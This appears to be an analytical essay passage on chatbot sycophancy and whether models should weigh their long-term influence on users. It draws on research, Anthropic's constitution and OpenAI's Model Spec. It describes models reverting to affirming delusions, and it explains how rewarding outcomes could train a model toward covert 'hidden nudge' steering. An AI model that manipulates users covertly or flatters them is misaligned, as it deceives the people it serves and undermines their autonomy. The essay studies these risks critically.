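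Direct instructions can also overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged between two parties, one of whom was the user. Researchers told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know. None of the instructions made much difference to Qwen2.5‑7B, a small open model. Most of them slightly reduced GPT‑4.1's bias towards the user, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a significant bias against the user. If the woman's sister really had been cruel, such a chatbot might side with the sister to avoid flattering the woman.

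Developers may be able to control agreement more precisely by changing a model's internal representations. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in which four researchers found separate representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. By acting on these representations, they could strengthen or weaken each tendency without noticeably changing the other two. A developer could use this method to reduce undeserved agreement without making the model contradict users who are right. This would work better than a blunt instruction, but it would still address only the kind of agreement in a reply, and even justified agreement can reinforce a user's habit of asking for verdicts every night.

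### Agreeing less or looking further ahead

Rewording works by removing information about the user. A model that receives only "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" can't defer to the user's conviction, or consider what agreement would do to someone already convinced, because the question contains no sign of that conviction. Rewording worked best of the treatments in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, but it also leaves the model least able to consider how its answer will affect the user later.

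Researchers could test any remedy for this difference by sending the same request from two simulated users, one asking a single question after a bad dinner and the other asking for a verdict for the fortieth time, having already stopped speaking to two relatives. A remedy that only reduces agreement should make both replies less agreeable by about the same amount. A model that weighs later effects should mainly change its reply to the second user, and the two replies should become similar again if the researchers remove the history from the context.

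*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) comes closest to testing a prompt about later effects, in a small set of experiments with simulated users. Partway through a delusional conversation, Luthra told the models that their engagement had made the user more confident. The models began to push back, but returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original argument. The same happened when Luthra told them to be honest or had them assess their own behaviour. The models could criticise the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge.

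Luthra suspects that the models were following their own earlier validating replies, though he didn't test this and ran most of the interventions on one model. His explanation fits the logs Mehta and colleagues analysed, in which a chatbot's earlier messages were the strongest influence on its later ones. If the explanation is right, a single reminder has to outweigh everything the model has already written, so a developer would need to repeat the reminder or have a fresh copy of the model review the conversation instead of continuing it.

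It also means that a test of one reply can make a prompt look more effective than it is. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used simulated conversations of 12 steps and found that every model tested tended to perpetuate delusions. If a prompt passed Dubois and colleagues' single-reply test but failed over 12 steps, it would have changed the model's first answer to the woman, but not what the model told her by the end of the evening.

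## Whether a model should weigh its influence on users

Even if a developer found a prompt or training method that reliably made the woman's chatbot consider the later effects of its answers, the developer shouldn't necessarily use it. A chatbot that can forecast how its answers will affect her could protect her from its own flattery, but it could also steer her towards a life that somebody else prefers for her.

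### What a concerned chatbot might do

People who argue about whether a chatbot should weigh its influence often have different actions in mind.

| Action | In the woman's case | Reason to do it, apart from its effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | "You wrote earlier that she was one hour late, not two." | Accuracy |
| Ask a question | "What happened before you shouted?" | The answer depends on it |
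| Withhold agreement | "I can't tell from this whether she meant to humiliate you." | Honesty |
| State a concern openly | "I've taken your side most evenings this month, and that may be making you too sure." | None, or at most candour about its own record |
| Steer silently | Mention only the facts most likely to make her call her sister | None |

An accurate and honest adviser would correct factual errors, ask questions and withhold agreement even without considering what the woman might become. Concern for her future could change how often the adviser does these things, but it isn't needed to justify them. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the adviser should voice concerns she didn't ask for or steer her without telling her.

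Three possible answers to tonight's question, whether she was right to leave the dinner, help to test the arguments. In a *plain yes*, the chatbot tells her she was right. In an *open concern*, it says that leaving makes sense if she felt humiliated, but that it has heard only her side and has agreed with her many times. It then asks how her sister would describe the evening. In a *hidden nudge*, it tells her she was right and adds some true remarks about how much people miss relatives they have lost touch with. It leaves out people who were glad of the distance, because it has predicted that this selection will get her to call.

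### The case for weighing influence

One argument for weighing influence is that a chatbot can't avoid having it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, draws on research on nudging to argue that people can rarely, if ever, convey information without some bias. The choice is therefore usually between kinds of influence. Cheng and colleagues' difficulty finding a neutral reply in their experiments supports this. But influencing people doesn't by itself create a duty to calculate the effect. A dictionary changes what its readers believe, but people don't expect its editors to tailor definitions to how they might affect each reader.

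A chatbot differs from a dictionary because developers train it on signals such as approval. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no test of single answers would penalise it. If neither the developer nor the model considers this effect, the training signal determines it.

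A critic could accept all of this and conclude that the developer should do the weighing. The developer could train a model to ask for the other side whenever a user gives one side of a quarrel, without predicting anything about the woman. This is a good reply, and the approach would avoid some of the risks of letting a model decide what is good for people. However, the developer must write one rule for everybody, and only the model has the text showing that this is her fortieth evening. Even if the rule covers long patterns, the model has to recognise one to apply it.

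Anderson and colleagues also appeal to what people expect of a good adviser. A parent doesn't grant every request for candy, a therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a mentor doesn't praise every idea. The parent is a poor comparison, because parents have authority over children that no adviser has over an adult. Therapy clients have agreed to be challenged, and therapists are accountable to their profession. The mentor is the closest comparison, but people choose their mentors and can see how a mentor's advice worked out for others.

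People's expectations are also less consistent than the argument suggests. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment who preferred to continue with an agreeable chatbot might still say that a good adviser should be candid. The argument has to rely on this general view of advisers, because people's choices in the moment often go against it.

The relationship itself may be another reason for a model to weigh its influence. Anderson and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, a 2025 paper by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, which argues that making an AI system serve people well requires attention to the social and emotional dynamics between the system and its user. The fortieth yes can be worse than the first, even if the wording is identical, because by the fortieth evening the woman may trust the chatbot more and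 consult other people less. But the importance of the relationship doesn't settle who should manage it. The woman could do so herself if she knew how often the chatbot had agreed with her.

### Paternalism and mistakes about what is good for her

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. The woman is an adult, and how often she asks the question is her own business. On this view, a chatbot that comments on her habit oversteps, like a waiter who comments on how often a customer orders wine.

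The best reply is that a chatbot that states its concern openly gives her something more to consider and takes no option away. She can ignore the concern, dispute it or tell the chatbot to stop. This reply is weaker if the chatbot keeps repeating the concern, because a remark that is candid the first time can become pressure by the tenth evening. Anderson and colleagues note that heavy-handed guidance can also provoke resistance, so a chatbot that keeps pressing her to see her sister's side may make her less willing to do so.

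Even if she consents, the chatbot could be wrong about what is good for her. If the sister has bullied her for years, a plain yes may be the best of the three answers, and the hidden nudge could send her back to someone who mistreats her. Voicing concern openly would have a downside too, since people who have been mistreated have often heard that there are two sides to every story.

Every policy carries this risk, because even a plain yes is a guess about the dinner. But if the chatbot states its concern openly and is wrong, she can reply that her cousins saw what happened and were appalled, and the next answer can take that into account. She can't correct a hidden nudge, because she doesn't know there is a forecast to dispute. This is a strong reason to prefer actions she can respond to when evidence of the chatbot's errors is scarce, as it is in family advice.

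### Covert steering

If a chatbot estimates the effect of each answer, its estimates may show that hidden influence works best. Cheng and colleagues found that an adviser's agreement swayed people more if they thought the adviser was objective, so an adviser that reveals its aim may sway them less.

Training can teach a model to deceive users even if nobody intends it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people call their sister after the model openly expresses concern, and 35 do so after a hidden nudge. If a developer rewards the model whenever someone calls, training will favour the hidden nudge. Any advantage for hidden influence would push training in the same direction. A reward for good outcomes therefore doesn't protect people from manipulation, and can even encourage it, with the excuse that it was good for them.

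Someone who wants models to weigh their influence can reply by limiting how a model may influence users, as well as what it may aim for. One test is whether an answer would still work if the user knew why the chatbot had chosen it. A gentle tone passes easily, because an upset user can benefit from it even if she knows why the chatbot is using it. The hidden nudge probably fails, because if the woman knew that the chatbot had left out everyone who was glad of the distance, she would want to hear about them before deciding.

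The test has limits. Every answer puts some things first and leaves others out, so there is no sharp line between ordinary emphasis and steering. The woman also can't check from inside the conversation whether the reason a chatbot gives for an answer is the real one.

### One company's values for millions of people

A friend with rigid ideas about family loyalty gives bad advice to a few people, but a chatbot can give the same slant to everyone who asks. In 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them had asked about a family quarrel, half a million people a week would have received advice shaped by one company's view of families. Even a modest bias toward reconciliation could then keep many people in touch with relatives they would be better off without.

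A company that ignores influence doesn't avoid this problem, because a model trained on approval also influences all its users in a particular direction. But the objection does show that the company needs to justify its standard to people who don't share its values. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic anchor the undefined ethical terms in its instructions for Claude in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

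This would give those terms a public source that no company controls, which is an advantage when a model's advice could affect someone's basic rights. It would help much less with a quarrel between sisters, because "flourishing" may mean closeness to family for one person and distance from it for another. No declaration settles whether the woman should go to a birthday party.

### Taking the standard from the user

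The alternative is to judge advice by the user's own values, but those can change, a difficulty Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser "drops anchor" if it sticks to the values a user started with, and "chases the horizon" if it adopts whatever values she currently says she holds. Lang rejects both as general policies, because the first ignores real change and the second indulges every lapse.

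He imagines an adviser that keeps two descriptions of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be, and gives advice that should narrow the gap. Suppose the woman says in January that she wants to be a more patient sister. In March the adviser reminds her, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The adviser misunderstood her in January.
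- Her values have really changed.
- She still holds the value but disowns it because living up to it is hard tonight. Philosophers call such weakness of will *akrasia*.

Lang's remedy is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser might ask the user whether she ever held the value, how she felt when reminded of it, and what has changed since. The more sudden, significant and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the adviser can expect. She only has to give the adviser reason to believe her values are new, not defend them. If the matter stays unclear, the adviser leaves its descriptions as they are and waits for more information.

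Co-reasoning answers the charge of covert steering well, because the adviser has to explain its doubts and the user can respond to them. But a tired user may then have to persuade software that she knows her own mind. Lang suggests that a feeling of having betrayed oneself is some evidence of akrasia, but a woman who is right to break with a cruel family might feel the same. Lang recognises this problem, citing Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery although he is doing the right thing. He therefore allows other evidence to outweigh such feelings.

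An adviser that describes its user can also change her. If she trusts its account of her over her own, she may accept a false claim about herself and then make it true. Lang calls this the *Interference Problem* and expects it to be worst for people who consult the adviser constantly and are isolated or impressionable. He proposes that, unless the user prefers otherwise, advisers default to cautious forms of influence, such as plain text and factual claims worded to bias her as little as possible.

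He also argues that many personalised assistants would carry less risk than one central system. That isn't very reassuring if most of them run on the same few models. Two sisters' assistants could each have detailed information about their own user's values and still share a trained tendency to tell her that she is right.

### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users' immediate preferences are a reasonable guide. Users could also choose a role for the model. A *concierge* carries out requests, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with the user, and a *coach* challenges the user.

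When the model disagreed with the woman, it would briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. The model would also watch for patterns that develop over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or loss of sleep. If it noticed one, it could slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different mode before making stronger suggestions. On her fortieth evening, this would probably produce something close to the open concern.

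The proposal answers the charge of paternalism well, because the user has asked for the challenge and can end it. For the same reason, it may not reach the people who need it most. Someone who enjoys nightly reassurance has little reason to choose a coach. Even if she chose one in January, she could switch back to the concierge on the evening she most wants a verdict. A developer could let her decide in advance that leaving coach mode takes effect the next day. She, rather than the company, would then be setting the limit, although the delay would have to exempt emergencies.

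The default mode also needs attention, because most people never change a default. If it keeps answering with a plain yes, most users will keep getting that answer. The argument that a trustworthy adviser doesn't flatter applies to this mode too, and it doesn't depend on a theory of well-being.

Another objection is that measuring well-being over weeks would be unreliable and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up surveys should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, and that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody audits. They concede that an opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu wording also steer people.

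The paper also includes harm to others among the things a well-being mode should limit. Without that limit, a model could recommend cutting off the sister because the woman would feel better, regardless of the effect on the sister. The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence that such a mode would leave users better off.

### Which actions each position accepts

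The positions disagree less about particular actions than their general arguments suggest.

| Position | Correct a fact | Ask a question | Withhold agreement | State a concern openly | Steer silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only what she asked | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if the answer depends on it | Yes, if the model can't know | Only if she asks | No |
| Anderson and colleagues' mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reason | Yes | No |
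| Lang's co-reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reason | Yes | Not by default |
| Best outcome by any means | If it helps | If it helps | If it helps | If it works best | If it works best |

Lang's entry for silent steering is qualified because he would let users choose how forceful their adviser is. The entry for Anderson and colleagues also needs a caveat because, although they require training to limit manipulation, they recommend trying a "nudge" before an open challenge and don't say whether the user would always know about the nudge.

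Simply answering yes fails even the narrowest standard, because the chatbot doesn't know whether the user was right, unless her account contains strong evidence, such as a message in which her sister admits intending to humiliate her. Secretly nudging her is acceptable only on the view that any means will do, and that view depends on predictions about individual lives that current models haven't been shown to make reliably. Reasonable people differ on whether the chatbot should openly raise a concern.

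The case for raising the concern openly grows stronger as the conversations continue. The chatbot would be speculating about a stranger on the first evening, but by the fortieth, if the earlier conversations are in its context, it has a record of what it told her and may have helped to make her so certain. Telling her about that record is more like an adviser disclosing an earlier mistake than judging how she should live. It also doesn't require an accurate forecast, because "I've agreed with you every time after hearing only your side" describes what has already happened.

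### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the current version of Claude's constitution, published on 21 January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what she wants at the moment. When a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, for instance, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it.

Claude should avoid sycophancy and avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

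The constitution also protects users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. To keep Claude from imposing its own idea of a good life, Anthropic points to widely shared judgements that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive, and that moralising is disrespectful.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It warns that training Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. So the model itself has to weigh its influence on the user. For the woman, it would have to judge whether she would endorse her nightly requests on reflection, though her answer might vary from one evening to another.

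OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first released in 2024 and revised repeatedly since. According to The Decoder, a version from early 2025 called for the model to be "a firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes human safety and human rights as paramount to the company's mission. In a post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI says it made explicit in the Spec that models should "support and respect users' real-world relationships" and avoid affirming certain ungrounded beliefs. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could include the woman's claim about her sister's motives.

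OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply unless a user or a business building on the model asks for something else. Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults. A model can adapt its tone to the conversation, but it needs an explicit instruction to depart from truthfulness or objectivity, so it shouldn't agree with a user merely because the user seems to want it to.

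OpenAI is more reluctant than Anthropic to have a model pursue people's good on its own initiative. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument concerns obedience and the good of society, so it doesn't rule out a model telling a user that her account is one-sided.

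| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Mostly judgement, with a few fixed limits | Ranked instructions, with hard rules and defaults |
| Well-being | Claude should weigh the user's long-term flourishing | OpenAI commits to optimising answers for user benefit |
| Reliance | Acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection | Models should respect real-world relationships |
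| Engagement | Only as a trusted friend is engaging | No optimising for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" |
| Sycophancy | To avoid, out of concern for well-being | To avoid, by default |
| Manipulation | Corrosive, like flattery and fostering isolation | No hidden instructions from OpenAI that intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity |
| Autonomy | Users decide matters within their own lives | Users can change the defaults, within the hard rules |

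Anthropic's approach gives Claude more freedom to respond differently on the fortieth evening than on the first, but it also increases the risk of error and of imposing values on the user. OpenAI's approach makes behaviour easier to predict and check. OpenAI justifies explicit policies partly on the grounds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, which is certainly true here, since the chatbot has never heard from the sister. However, a written policy can miss a slow pattern if each request looks ordinary on its own. Both companies' instructions discourage the model from simply agreeing or covertly steering the user, and both allow it to raise a concern openly without clearly requiring it to.

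### Whether the models comply

A model may not behave as instructed, and both companies acknowledge this. Anthropic writes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. For example, OpenAI had already called for a firm sounding board when it released the flattering version of GPT‑4o in April 2025.

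The broadest published measure comes from Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog. They tested 225 specific parts of the company's Model Spec with 596 short conversations. A grading model scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT‑4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT‑5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT‑5.4 Thinking in 87%.

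These figures suggest real improvement, though Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each case is. Some of the gain comes from testing older models against newer rules. The grader was GPT‑5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Human checks of the scoring guidelines reduce but don't remove the risk that it favoured its own style.

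The test averages fewer than three conversations per part of the Spec, so it can provide little evidence about sycophancy in particular. It also uses simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among the things they still want to add.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to its default GPT‑5 model achieved a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests and clinicians' reviews. It isn't informative without the starting rate, because an 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models, which at least makes it possible to compare releases.

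Anthropic has no comparable score for the whole constitution, but it does publish Claude's results on tests of sycophancy. Its study of personal guidance is more relevant to the woman. In that study, Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of the conversations about relationships. Those conversations took place about two months after Anthropic published the constitution, but the study doesn't separate models trained on the new text from older ones, so it can't show whether the new instructions helped.
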